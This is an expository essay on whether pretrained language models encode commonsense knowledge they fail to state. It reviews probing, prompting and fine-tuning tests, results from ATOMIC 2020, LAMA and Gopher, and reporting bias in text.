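# Whether Pretrained Language Models Encode Commonsense Knowledge They Do Not Express

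## What it means for a model to encode or express a fact

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training that hold whatever the model has learned. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run the model over a vast body of text and adjust the parameters to improve its predictions. They do not enter facts one by one, but a model that correctly continues "The capital of France is" has learned a fact about France in the process. Since about 2019, researchers have asked how much factual knowledge models acquire this way.

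Much of that research concerns encyclopaedic facts such as capitals and birthplaces. Commonsense facts, such as that bread is made of dough or that an allergy can stop someone adopting a cat, differ in that nearly everyone knows them and writers often leave them implied. *Commonsense Knowledge Reasoning and Generation with Pre-trained Language Models* (Bhargava and Ng, 2022) defines commonsense knowledge as what most people accept about everyday life, including practical knowledge of how the world works.

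Language models have often failed to state commonsense facts when asked directly, but a different prompt or a little more training has then brought out many of them. Whether the models already had those facts from pretraining depends partly on experimental evidence and partly on what it means for a model to "have" a fact.

### A cat and an allergy

Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020), in *(COMET-)ATOMIC 2020*, built a knowledge graph, which is a collection of facts in a fixed format. It holds 1.33 million of them, each as a tuple with three parts: a head, a relation and a tail. The cat example looks like this:

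(X adopts a cat, HinderedBy, X is allergic to cats)

The team gathered more than 100,000 hindrances by telling paid workers that a person wanted to do something but couldn't, and asking why. The team wanted personal, situational and social reasons. In the cat example, these might be an allergy, a lack of pet shops nearby, or a landlord who forbids pets.

To test a model on a tuple, a researcher has to turn it into ordinary text. For human judges, Hwang and colleagues worded the HinderedBy relation as "can be hindered by". A prompt (the text that a model receives and continues) could therefore be "X wants to adopt a cat. This can be hindered by". The model expresses the fact if its continuation mentions the allergy. In another common design, described by Bhargava and Ng, the researcher writes one sentence template per relation, fills in one end of the tuple, blanks out the other, and checks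 the model's guess against the original. By convention, a model that guesses correctly is counted as possessing the fact.

That convention works better for birthplaces than for commonsense facts such as what might stop someone from adopting a cat. A person has one place of birth, but a landlord can prevent an adoption just as an allergy can, so a model that answers "the landlord" when the tuple gives an allergy fails to match it without saying anything false. Hwang and colleagues also had three people judge each generated tuple. The acceptance rate is the share of these tuples that a majority of raters judge always, often, sometimes or likely true. This score is fairer, but it measures whether the model produces plausible statements, not whether it expresses a particular fact.

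The cat prompt is zero-shot, so it contains no worked examples. A few-shot prompt puts several completed tuples before the question. Fine-tuning instead changes a pretrained model's parameters by training it further on a smaller set of examples. A knowledge model is a language model fine-tuned on a knowledge graph to write a tail for any head and relation, and the standard design is called COMET. Hwang and colleagues tested theirs on unseen entities, which are heads that appear in no fine-tuning example but may well have appeared in the pretraining text.

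Hwang and colleagues asked, "Do pretrained language models already encode commonsense knowledge?" Their pretrained model expressed little of it zero-shot. Fine-tuned models did far better, even on entities that the fine-tuning examples had not mentioned, so Hwang and colleagues reasoned that the models' representations of those entities came from pretraining. One possible explanation, the interface reading, is that fine-tuning mainly taught the models how to state what their parameters already held. Hwang and colleagues did not commit to this reading. They described their conclusions as mixed, said that the answer depends on the ambiguous meaning of "encode", and left it to others to separate learning facts from learning to state them.

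### Four senses of "encode"

A model encodes a fact if its parameters hold that fact in some usable form. "Usable" can mean at least four things, and each suggests a different test.

- Some prompt brings the fact out. The test is to vary the wording until the model mentions the allergy or the researcher runs out of wordings.
- A probe can read the fact from the model's internal states, the long lists of numbers that the model computes between prompt and output. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train for this purpose. It receives the internal state and never the prompt.
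- A little training brings the fact out. The test is to fine-tune on a few other facts and then ask about the cat.
- The model uses the fact in its own computation. The test is to alter the internal state that supposedly carries the fact and see whether the output changes to match.

A model can encode or express a fact in one of these senses but not in another. A probe may detect information that the model does not use when it writes, and a model may fail to state a fact under every prompt tried but state it after training on a few dozen examples.

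All four tests are meant to elicit a fact the model already encodes, but any of them can go wrong by supplying the fact instead.

Nobody would credit a model with the allergy fact after a prompt that describes X sneezing around cats, but the problem is harder to spot when an automatic search finds the prompt. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) searched for short strings of tokens (words or pieces of words) that, when placed before a passage from Wikipedia, would make a chosen token the model's top prediction for what comes next. They tested three models, the largest with 40 billion parameters. Strings of ten tokens or fewer could make the passage's actual next token the top prediction at least 97% of the time. This does not show that the models had hidden knowledge of the correct continuations, because the search also worked for other tokens. It could make any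 of the 75 most likely tokens the top prediction at least 85% of the time, and strings of four tokens or fewer turned some of the least likely tokens into the most likely.

A search that strong could probably get "spoons" out of the cat prompt as well as "allergies". If "some prompt" means any string at all, a model encodes a great many falsehoods. The remedy is to restrict the prompts. Researchers can fix the wording before looking at the answer, use the same wording for many heads, and count how often the same effort produces a false tail. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts prompts to text that resembles the training passage that probably contained the fact, cut off before the answer.

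Probes learn from labelled examples, so a probe can learn the labels or anything that happens to correlate with them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) discusses probes that Azaria and Mitchell trained to tell true statements from false ones using only a model's internal states. The probes were impressively accurate, but the data contained sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly" and none with "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy fell even when the probes had received some training on other negated sentences, so they were not detecting truth. A probing result therefore means little until the probe has worked on phrasings and topics outside its training data.

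Training is the case that matters most for Hwang and colleagues' question. Suppose the fine-tuning data contain (X adopts a dog, HinderedBy, X is allergic to dogs). The head "X adopts a cat" is unseen, but the model can now complete it by doing little more than swapping one animal for another. One control is to give the same training to a network that has had no pretraining, which Hwang and colleagues did with BART, the architecture behind their best knowledge model. Raters accepted 54.9% of the tails from the network without pretraining, against 84.5% from the pretrained one. So the training tuples alone, more than a million of them, were enough for the network to produce acceptable tails over half the time. The remaining gap of about 30 points reflects more than commonsense, because the network without pretraining also had to learn English from the tuples.

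A finer control is to measure how much the training supplied. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, do so in bits. A model that gives the right answer a probability *p* needs −log₂ *p* bits to encode that answer, so a surprising answer costs more. Train the model one example at a time and record the cost of each answer just before the model learns from it. Then subtract what the finished model would pay, on average, for a new example of the same kind. The sum of these differences is the excess description length:

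EDL = Σᵢ [ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − L_test(θ*) ]

Here ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the model's loss on the *i*-th answer after training on *i* − 1 examples, and L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on fresh examples. Suppose a model's loss starts 4 bits per answer above its final level. If it stays there for 10 examples and then drops at once to that level, the model has absorbed 40 bits. If it stays there for 10,000 examples before dropping, the model has absorbed 40,000 bits. The smaller total suggests that training elicited what the model already encoded, while the larger one suggests that training taught it something new.

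Two results from Donoway and colleagues' toy models complicate this. Learning the answer format briefly adds to the count of bits early in training, for reasons unrelated to new capabilities. A single example can also remove many bits of uncertainty about which rule governs the data. The dog tuple may be such an example, since it hints at a general rule about allergies and animals. A low count is therefore good evidence that training did not supply thousands of unrelated facts, but weaker evidence that it did not supply a fact that follows from a simple rule.

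Testing whether a network uses a fact requires a mapping between patterns of activity in the network and something meaningful, such as "the thing that hinders X". The researcher swaps one pattern for another and checks whether the output changes as the mapping predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, an unrestricted mapping can make any algorithm fit any deep neural network perfectly. In its experiments, even networks with random, untrained parameters scored almost perfectly. Untrained networks hold no facts, so their high scores came from the mapping.

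Many researchers therefore allow only linear mappings, or weighted sums. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that some neuroscientists consider arbitrary linear mappings too permissive, while others consider them needlessly restrictive. It also notes that no one had yet found a pretrained large language model in which a non-linear representation carries a causal variable, although small networks trained on narrow tasks seem to contain non-linear representations. Current evidence supports the linear limit as a sensible default but does not establish it as a general rule.

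### Is there one fact to find?

The discussion so far has assumed that a fact is a single item that different tests reach by different routes. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested that assumption on encyclopaedic facts about capitals, official languages, the countries of landmarks, company headquarters and musicians' instruments. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 230 facts at 105 points in its training, using six formats that included sentence completion, open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false. If the model drew on one store for all the formats, a fact it could retrieve in one format should also be available in every other format it had mastered. This did not hold in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases they could check. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the figure was 50.3%.

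They then searched other models for the components responsible. In the results they present as representative, which concern official languages, switching off a small set of components cut accuracy on one fact in one format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%.

Commonsense facts may be different. Text mentions allergies and pets in many kinds of sentence, so a model might learn the fact connecting them in a form that works across formats, or it might learn many partial copies. Still, the result is a reason to be suspicious of any claim that a model encodes a fact unless the claim specifies how the model is asked.

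### What a failed prompt shows

Suppose the model continues the cat prompt with "a good night's sleep". The argument from there goes as follows.

1. The model did not mention the allergy, so it did not express the fact in response to this prompt.
2. If the parameters hold nothing that links allergies to adoption, a failure is what one would expect.
3. If the parameters hold the link but this prompt does not reach it, a failure is again what one would expect.
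4. So the failure alone does not settle whether the fact is absent or merely inaccessible.

Calderon and colleagues make the same point about accuracy scores, which count both kinds of failure alike. Donoway and colleagues make it about capabilities in general, since zero-shot performance can start out the same whether a capability is latent or missing.

A failure is some evidence that the model does not encode the fact. The model will nearly always fail if the fact is absent, and it will fail some fraction *f* of the time if the fact is encoded, so by Bayes' rule one failure multiplies the odds of absence by roughly 1/*f*. A failure therefore doubles the odds if the model fails on half of all prompts for facts it encodes, but barely changes them if it fails on 95%. With *f* at one half, failures on ten independent prompts would multiply the odds by about a thousand, which would be strong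 evidence. But prompts are rarely independent. If the model continues one version of the cat prompt as if it were the opening of a short story, it may well do the same with the other nine. Estimating *f* also requires a set of facts that some other test has shown to be encoded.

Correct answers also call for caution. If a model answers "an allergy" when asked what might stop X from adopting a cat, but gives the same answer for a goldfish, its answer about the cat is probably weak evidence that it encodes the fact that people can be allergic to cats.

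### Competence and performance

Linguists face this problem with people. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's actual use of it. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an idealised speaker with no lapses of memory or attention. Linguists have to infer the rules a real speaker has mastered from speech that contains many false starts and changes of plan.

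Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines, chiefly systems that classify images. He illustrates it with babies, who drop their favourite toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But in experiments they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. Firestone thinks they knew about gravity all along and that poor motor control hid this knowledge.

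In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) define a language model's competence as its computational capacity to meet a standard of success under fair testing conditions. This definition does not rely on a human notion of knowledge. Competence and performance can differ in either direction, as when a student who lacks competence passes by cheating or a competent student fails because of anxiety. Millière and Rathkopf criticize researchers for readily inferring incompetence from a model's failures without checking for other causes, of which they describe three.

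A test may require a skill beyond the knowledge it is meant to measure. Asking a model which of two sentences is better English requires it to answer a question about sentences. Comparing the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences does not require this, and often gives better results. The commonsense equivalent would be to compare the probabilities of "allergies" and "spoons" after the cat prompt instead of asking the model to grade a statement.

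A model may also fail to express a fact because it gets too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf tested an experimental model that can repeat its internal steps before answering. In their commonsense puzzle, someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars needs larger jars because something is too big, and the model had to identify what. It favoured "jars" with few steps but moved to the right answer, "glow sticks", with more steps, even though its parameters stayed the same.

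The remaining cause is interference. Small networks that learn a general method for a type of arithmetic can keep making errors for a while because answers they memorised earlier interfere with it. Millière and Rathkopf argue against calling this merely a fragile competence, because researchers can isolate the general mechanism and show that it works. That is a good argument where someone has done so.

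The analogy with linguistics is limited because Chomsky used "competence" to mean a system of rules that can generate endlessly many sentences, and he expressly rejected the idea of an inventory of items. A tuple about cats and allergies is such an item. A speaker who can form one English question can usually form thousands, but a model that can state one hindrance may not know another. The distinction between competence and performance therefore shows that a model can fail to state a fact it knows, but it gives no reason to presume that the model knows a particular fact when it fails to state it.

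### What would count as evidence of absence

If every failure can be blamed on an awkward prompt, no result could refute the claim that a model encodes a fact. Firestone's other examples show how to avoid this problem. To test whether chimpanzees fail to speak only because they have the wrong vocal tract, researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Since he failed even without the suspected obstacle, researchers could more safely conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence. In a simpler case, an English speaker who has never learned Mandarin fails to understand it because they lack the knowledge.

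For a language model, several findings would point the same way.

- A fixed and varied set of prompts, some with worked examples, fails on the cat fact while bringing out comparable facts.
- Fine-tuning on other hindrances improves the format of the answers and leaves their content no better than that of a network without pretraining.
- The model takes as long to learn real hindrances as to learn invented ones of the same form. If pretraining had left any trace of the real ones, they should come faster.
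- A probe does no better on the pretrained model than on an untrained copy.

The pretraining text or the model's size could also give grounds for concluding that a model lacks a fact. The text is hard to use for commonsense, since a fact that nobody states outright may still follow from thousands of stories. Size sets a firmer but loose limit on what a model can hold. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that models in the GPT family can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a ceiling of about 2 bits per parameter for factual knowledge. GPT2-XL, the model that Hwang and colleagues tested zero-shot, has 1.5 billion parameters, so by these figures it can hold between 3 and 5.4 billion bits. If each of the 1.33 million tuples in ATOMIC 2020 needed 100 bits, together they would take 133 million bits, less than 5% of that capacity.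 The model cannot hold everything in its training text, but lack of capacity is a poor explanation for its not knowing about allergies.

None of this is proof, because a longer search might always find something. The claim stays refutable if it states in advance how much effort will be needed to bring the fact out. "The model encodes the allergy fact" is too loose to test, but "Fifty training examples that mention neither pets nor allergies will bring the fact out of this model, and will not bring it out of a copy without pretraining" could easily prove false.

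### Conditions for belief

Philosophers have set requirements for belief that go beyond storing a fact. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, each a matter of degree, for counting a model's internal representation as belief-like. Offering people bets can reveal what they believe, but a model cannot receive a payoff, so the two philosophers propose examining its internals instead.

Accuracy requires that the representation, once decoded, is mostly right about things the model can be expected to have right. Coherence requires that it is consistent with logic and meaning. "An allergy can stop X adopting a cat" and its negation should decode to opposite truth values, and rewording either statement should not change the result. Uniformity requires that one decoding method works across subjects as different as cats and cities. Use requires that the model draws on the representation when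 it generates text. Their example of use involves a commonsense fact. A prompt describes someone going out in the rain who could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If a researcher pushed the internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and the model's advice changed from the umbrella to the newspaper, that would be evidence that the model was using the fact.

No single condition is enough to show that a model encodes a fact. Probes chosen for accuracy failed on negated statements. Probes chosen for coherence may track something other than truth, because many other properties are just as coherent, such as being what most Westerners believe. There is also weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the direction in a model's internal states that separates true from false can differ between affirmative and negated statements, even when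 both are about cities.

Commonsense facts make it even harder to tell whether a model represents what is true or what is widely believed. Herrmann and Levinstein advise starting from obvious truths, as one would when interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, and commonsense facts fit that description. But a commonsense fact is by definition one that nearly everyone accepts. In a dataset of such facts, the true sentences are also the widely believed ones, so a probe trained on them cannot show which of the two properties the model represents. Distinguishing them requires popular misconceptions, which are not commonsense facts.

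Herrmann and Levinstein were also sceptical about finding stable beliefs from behaviour alone. More recent work suggests that whether this is possible depends on the model. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's underlying belief from a large number of its responses, then measures how much of that belief's predictive power can be recovered from the model's answer to one direct question asking for a probability. For the best models, the single answer recovers over 90%. For weak models, it recovers considerably less, and the inferred belief itself is much less closely connected to what the model does.

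### Can a fact be knowledge if the model cannot use it?

One might object that if the allergy fact affects nothing a model writes until the model is fine-tuned, then the model did not know the fact beforehand, and saying that it did explains none of its behaviour. The use condition supports this objection, as does the stricter definition of Calderon and colleagues, who say that a model knows a fact only if it answers correctly under every phrasing they try.

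The objection seems right about the word "knowledge", and it is a good reason to distinguish "encode" from "know". But it does not settle where the fact came from. If fifty examples about other subjects lead a model to produce thousands of facts that appear in none of them, then those facts came from pretraining, whether or not we say the model "knew" them beforehand. A failed prompt also doesn't show that the model cannot use a fact. A model that fails to complete "This can be hindered by" correctly might still use the fact when writing a story, for example by having an allergic character leave the animal shelter without a cat.

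The objection is strongest against claims that rest on a probe alone. A probe can find information that the rest of the network does not use. Until an intervention on that information changes the output, the result is evidence about the internal state and the probe, but very little evidence about what the model can do.

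## What zero-shot prompting found

Early results were encouraging. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) asked whether a pretrained model could replace a database of facts. They built a test called LAMA, in which each fact becomes a sentence with one word missing, such as "Ravens can ___". A model counts as knowing the fact if it ranks the right word, "fly", above all others. BERT scored highest. The format suited it because its pretraining consisted largely of filling in hidden words from the text on either side.

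The commonsense part of LAMA comes from ConceptNet, a knowledge graph originally built from everyday statements written by members of the public. Petroni and colleagues took 11,458 of its facts, covering 16 relations, all with one-word answers. For each fact, they found a sentence that contained both its subject and its object, and blanked out the object. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, ranked the right word first out of about 21,000 candidates for 19.2% of the facts. The smaller BERT-base scored 15.6%, and none of the other four models scored above 6.2%.

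Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 4.8% on the commonsense facts, about 14 points below BERT-large's 19%. On encyclopaedic facts from the database Wikidata, BERT-large scored 32.3%, but the same kind of guessing would have scored 22.0%, so BERT-large's lead was smaller, at about 10 points.

The scoring was also strict. For "Typing requires ___", the expected answer was "speed", but BERT-large ranked "patience" higher. For "A pond is for ___", the expected answer was "fish", but it ranked "swimming" higher. Petroni and colleagues removed other answers listed as correct in their data before ranking the candidates, but correct answers missing from the data still counted as wrong.

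Petroni and colleagues argued that their scores were a lower bound on what the models knew, because they used one wording per fact and could find better wordings for some relations. That is reasonable as far as wording goes, but a model can also get the right answer for a poor reason. They warned that BERT might only have learned which words tend to occur together. Such a model might answer "fly" whenever a sentence asks what a bird can do, which is right for most birds but wrong for penguins.

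### A harder set of relations

Hwang and colleagues thought this success was limited to a narrow kind of fact. Text often states outright that a mango is a fruit, so a model can learn it easily. They built ATOMIC 2020 around facts they expected to be harder for models. Of its 23 relations, nine concern social interaction (how Y feels after X votes for Y), seven concern physical things (what a popcorn bucket is for) and seven concern events (what might happen before or after X runs out of steam, or might prevent X from doing something).

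About two-thirds of the tuples in ATOMIC 2020 came from an older graph called ATOMIC, which covers social situations. Another 172,000 came from ConceptNet, after the team removed most of that graph, including relations such as "is a kind of" that a language model could easily recover. Because the facts were selected partly for being difficult, a low score doesn't mean that the model would do as badly on everyday facts in general.

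The zero-shot test used GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had trained on text from about 8 million web pages. Hwang and colleagues wrote an English prompt by hand for each relation. They then sampled 5,000 pairs of a head and a relation from the test portion of the graph and had the model write the tails by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Greedy decoding gives only one answer per prompt, so the test would have missed a good second choice.

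The raters came from a pool of 173 paid workers who had passed a short qualifying test. Besides the labels that count towards the acceptance rate, they could call a tuple farfetched or invalid, or decline to judge it if they didn't know the concepts. Hwang and colleagues put samples of the graphs' own tuples through the same procedure, which allows a comparison.

| Knowledge graph | Acceptance rate of the graph's own tuples | Acceptance rate of GPT-2 XL's tuples, zero-shot |
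|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC 2020 | 91.3% | 36.6% |
| ATOMIC | 88.5% | 38.3% |
| ConceptNet | 88.6% | 50.3% |
| TransOMCS | 41.7% | 28.7% |

The TransOMCS figure is the least informative. A program extracted that graph's 18 million tuples from web text, and raters accepted fewer than half of the ones they saw. When the head makes no sense, there may be no sensible tail to find. The other three graphs are a fairer test, and the gap between the columns ranges from 38 points on ConceptNet to 55 on ATOMIC 2020.

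Still, GPT-2 XL wrote something acceptable over a third of the time on the graph designed to be hard for it. The rate varied widely between relations. On HinderedBy, the relation in the example about adopting a cat, raters accepted only about five of the model's 378 tuples (1.3%). They accepted 96.9% of the HinderedBy tuples that people had written, so they had no trouble with the relation itself.

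### A prompt that is barely a sentence

GPT-2 XL's rate of 1.3% is suspiciously low, because many hindrances, such as having no time or no money, apply to almost anything. A program that answered "PersonX doesn't have time" to every question would probably score much higher without encoding anything about cats, vets or holidays. GPT-2 XL was therefore probably failing to offer hindrances at all, rather than offering poor ones.

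The wording is an obvious suspect. Hwang and colleagues describe their zero-shot prompts without printing them, but a follow-up by several of the same researchers, Da, Le Bras and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Commonsense Emergence in Few-shot Knowledge Models*, prints a template for each of the 23 relations. For HinderedBy, the template is the head followed by "is hindered by". Filling in the head as it appears in the graph gives:

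PersonX adopts a cat is hindered by

This line has two main verbs and no proper subject, and "PersonX" is a placeholder that rarely appears in ordinary writing. A person who saw the line in an exercise would work out from the context that the answer should be an obstacle. GPT-2 XL had no such context, and more garbled text is a good prediction of what follows a garbled line.

Even if the model treats the line as a clumsy sentence, greedy decoding may prevent it from producing the graph's answer, "X is allergic to cats". The most probable word after "hindered by" is likely to be something like "the" or "a", which starts a noun phrase, while the graph's answer is a full clause starting with "X".

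Other templates produce normal English, such as "Bread is made up of" and "You are likely to find a wrench in". These work because the heads of physical relations are mostly nouns, but the heads of social and event relations are mostly whole clauses, which produce prompts like "PersonX votes for PersonY is seen as". So the kinds of knowledge that Hwang and colleagues found hardest for the model are largely the kinds that fit worst into a simple template. If their prompts resembled those of Da and colleagues, ungrammatical prompts explain some of the gap between ConceptNet and the two ATOMIC graphs.

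HinderedBy could not account for much of the overall result. Leaving out all 378 HinderedBy tuples raises GPT-2 XL's acceptance rate on ATOMIC 2020 from 36.6% to just under 40%. The model also failed on most prompts for the other relations taken together, and bad grammar can't fully explain those failures.

A much larger model did only slightly better with zero-shot prompting. Da and colleagues report a zero-shot rate of 39.9% for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2 XL. GPT-3's rate rose above 70% when the prompt included a few completed tuples, so its zero-shot score was evidently a poor measure of what it could produce.

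### How much of a score needs the question?

One way around the problem of awkward continuations is to let the model choose from a list. The researcher gives each answer a score based on how probable the model finds it after the question, and the highest score counts as the model's choice. The model never has to write anything. Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, in this way. Their usual score was the average log-probability per token:

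s(y | x) = (1 / |y|) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the question, y is an answer and |y| is the answer's length in tokens. Dividing by the length stops long answers from scoring lower merely because they contain more tokens.

The main control was an answer-only baseline, which scores each answer by its probability without the question, s(y), and picks the highest. In one example, Tracy takes Jesse's students on a field trip and pays for everyone, and the model has to say whether Tracy is "giving", "selfish" or "very generous". With no mention of Tracy or the trip, nothing should favour one description over another, so the baseline should do no better than chance.

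The zero-shot tests used four benchmarks. Each HellaSwag item has a short story and four possible endings. Each WinoGrande item has a sentence with an ambiguous reference and two candidates for what it refers to. Social IQa contains questions about people's feelings and motives, based on the ATOMIC knowledge base, and PIQA contains household tasks with two possible methods for each.

| Benchmark | Chance | Gopher, answers only | Gopher, zero-shot | Gain from seeing the question |
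|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 57.0% | 79.1% | 22.1 points |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 50.8% | 71.1% | 20.3 points |
| Social IQa | 33% | 36.3% | 50.2% | 13.9 points |
| PIQA | 50% | 73.2% | 80.5% | 7.3 points |

Gopher scored 73.2% on PIQA when given only the answer choices, so its full score of 80.5% is weaker evidence of physical commonsense than it looks. On WinoGrande, by contrast, the answers alone were almost useless, so nearly all of Gopher's lead over chance came from combining them with the rest of the sentence.

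Hoffmann and colleagues attribute high answer-only scores to surface cues and quirks of how people wrote the wrong answers. These probably explain part of the scores, but the baseline doesn't separate them from commonsense. For example, if one answer for making a Halloween lantern puts a candle in a milk bottle and another puts a fish in it, a reader can tell which is more sensible without seeing the question, but needs some knowledge of candles and fish to do so. The answer-only score shows how much of a result needs no knowledge of the question, but some of that part may still depend on knowledge of the world.

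The choice of formula also made a large difference. An alternative score, pointwise mutual information, measures how much the question raises an answer's probability:

PMI(y, x) = log [ p(y | x) / p(y) ]

Hoffmann and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter relative of Gopher with several formulas for scoring answers and several ways of presenting the questions. Between the worst and best combinations, its accuracy ranged from 50.8% to 70.5% on HellaSwag and from 62.5% to 78.7% on PIQA, and the formula mattered most. On Social IQa and WinoGrande, the range was under 5 points. HellaSwag and PIQA were also the two benchmarks where the correct answer was easiest to guess from the answers alone, so larger ranges would be expected there if some formulas reward such guessing and others correct for it.

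Larger models benefited more from the question. The smallest, with 44 million parameters, gained only 2.8 points on WinoGrande, while Gopher gained 20.3. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a line to results from six model sizes and estimated that a model would need at least 1.4 trillion parameters to match people on HellaSwag, and over 100 trillion on the other three benchmarks. This forecast is now dated because it extended a trend in one family of models, trained in one way, and assumed that only size would change. Developers have since changed the training data and methods as well.

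### Facts that people seldom write down

The failures described so far could all come from the way the models were tested. But there is also good reason to think that some commonsense facts never got into the models, because people tend to say what their listeners don't already know. The philosopher Paul Grice made this a maxim of conversation, that speakers should give as much information as the situation requires and no more. Saying "She breathed all afternoon" violates it. A model that learns only from text may therefore overestimate how often rare events happen and underestimate how often common ones do. Researchers call this reporting bias.

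In 2013, Gordon and Van Durme's *Reporting bias and knowledge acquisition* measured how text distorts the frequency of events, using counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" occurred 2,843,529 times, nearly four times as often as "breathed", which occurred 725,034 times. "Was late" was about fifteen times as common as "was on time".

Raw counts probably overstate the problem for a system that does more than count words. Gordon and Van Durme also report figures for Knext, a program that extracts general claims from text. It extracted a relevant claim about breathing 41,215 times and one about murder only 16,890 times, which reverses the order. These figures still misrepresent how common each is in human life, but less than the raw counts do.

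Reporting bias is also a poor explanation for the HinderedBy result, because people do write about obstacles. People rarely tell a story in which X wants a cat and simply gets one, but an allergy or a landlord who forbids pets makes the story worth telling. If reporting bias were the main cause of GPT-2 XL's failures, the model should have done relatively well on HinderedBy.

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, repeated the earlier study with BERT, GPT-2 XL and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. They used published statistics to estimate how often various actions and events occur in real life, from blinking to being murdered. They then compared these estimates with word counts and with the probabilities the models gave to verbs after openings like "The person is". They measured the mismatch with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions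 are identical and grows as they become more different. The divergence from the real-life estimates was 2.94 for word counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2 XL.

Overall, the models reflected how often people do things somewhat less accurately than the word counts did. They improved on the counts for some everyday actions, such as blinking and eating, but did worse on others, including breathing, and they exaggerated the frequency of rare events even more than text does. BERT's top suggestion after "The person is" was "killed". Shwartz and Choi point out that BERT was trained on Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people.

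This is less clearly a mistake on BERT's part. The task is to predict the word that follows "The person is", not how often something happens, and in an encyclopaedia "killed" is a much better prediction than "breathing". Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that a model's scores are not frequencies, but defend the comparison by arguing that researchers often use such scores to judge what is plausible. The result is a convincing warning against that practice, but weak evidence that BERT lacked the knowledge that people breathe.

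Their test of what happens next has a similar problem, because the result depends on how words are selected from the model's probabilities. They gave GPT-2 XL the sentence "The man turned on the faucet" followed by "As a result". With the same parameters, one selection method produced water gushing out of the sink, and another produced the man's blood spraying everywhere. A separate test avoided sampling by having the model choose between two causes or effects. The result was weak: the model was right 61% of the time, against 55% for always picking the more common option.

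### The colour of a banana

Colour is a cleaner test because the question is simple and people largely agree on the answer. Shwartz and Choi tested it by hiding colour words in Wikipedia sentences, but they counted whatever colour Wikipedia mentioned as correct, even if it was occasionally an unusual one, such as blue for a cat. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) instead paid workers to rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours. For 198 of the objects, such as carrots and spinach, one colour clearly dominates.

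The bias appears in Google's collection of books, where "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana", presumably because writers see no need to say that a banana is yellow. More generally, writers named a colour in 5.6% of mentions of single-colour objects and in 20.3% of mentions of things like shirts and cars, which can be any colour.

Paik and colleagues then tested 14 text-only models from the GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT families. On single-colour objects, the best GPT-2 model picked the right colour 40.4% of the time and the best RoBERTa model 42.9%. Choosing the colour that most often precedes the object's name in Google Books would have scored 43.9%. The models' full colour rankings also correlated more strongly with the Google Books counts (0.63 on average) than with the human ratings (0.40). These results favour the models, because for each object the researchers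 kept the result from whichever of several templates worked best.

From this, Paik and colleagues concluded that reporting bias inherently limits what a model can learn from text alone. Their evidence is strong that the models followed the text, but weaker that obvious facts are affected most. The models' correlation with human ratings was 0.40 for single-colour objects and 0.43 for objects that can be any colour, a small difference compared with the variation between individual objects.

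A year later, results from larger models undermined the conclusion. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) used the same objects and a single prompt, "It is known that most bananas have the color", changing the object's name each time. The table gives zero-shot results for four sizes of GPT-3 on the single-colour objects. The sizes are outside estimates because OpenAI hadn't disclosed the exact figures.

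| GPT-3 version | Right colour ranked first | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 20.2% | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 1.3 billion | 30.8% | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| 6.7 billion | 39.9% | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 175 billion | 71.2% | 0.51 | 0.62 |

The three smaller versions did no better than word counts from books. The largest did far better, and by that size the model's resemblance to the word counts had stopped growing. The largest version's first choice was usually right, but its ranking of all 11 colours still matched the word counts better than it matched people's judgments.

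A zero-shot score can still understate what a model encodes. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, got 53.0% of the single-colour objects right with no examples in the prompt and 80.8% with five. Liu and colleagues looked at ten of PaLM's errors and found only one clear mistake, a red picnic basket. The others seemed to come from ambiguous questions or from how the dataset was built.

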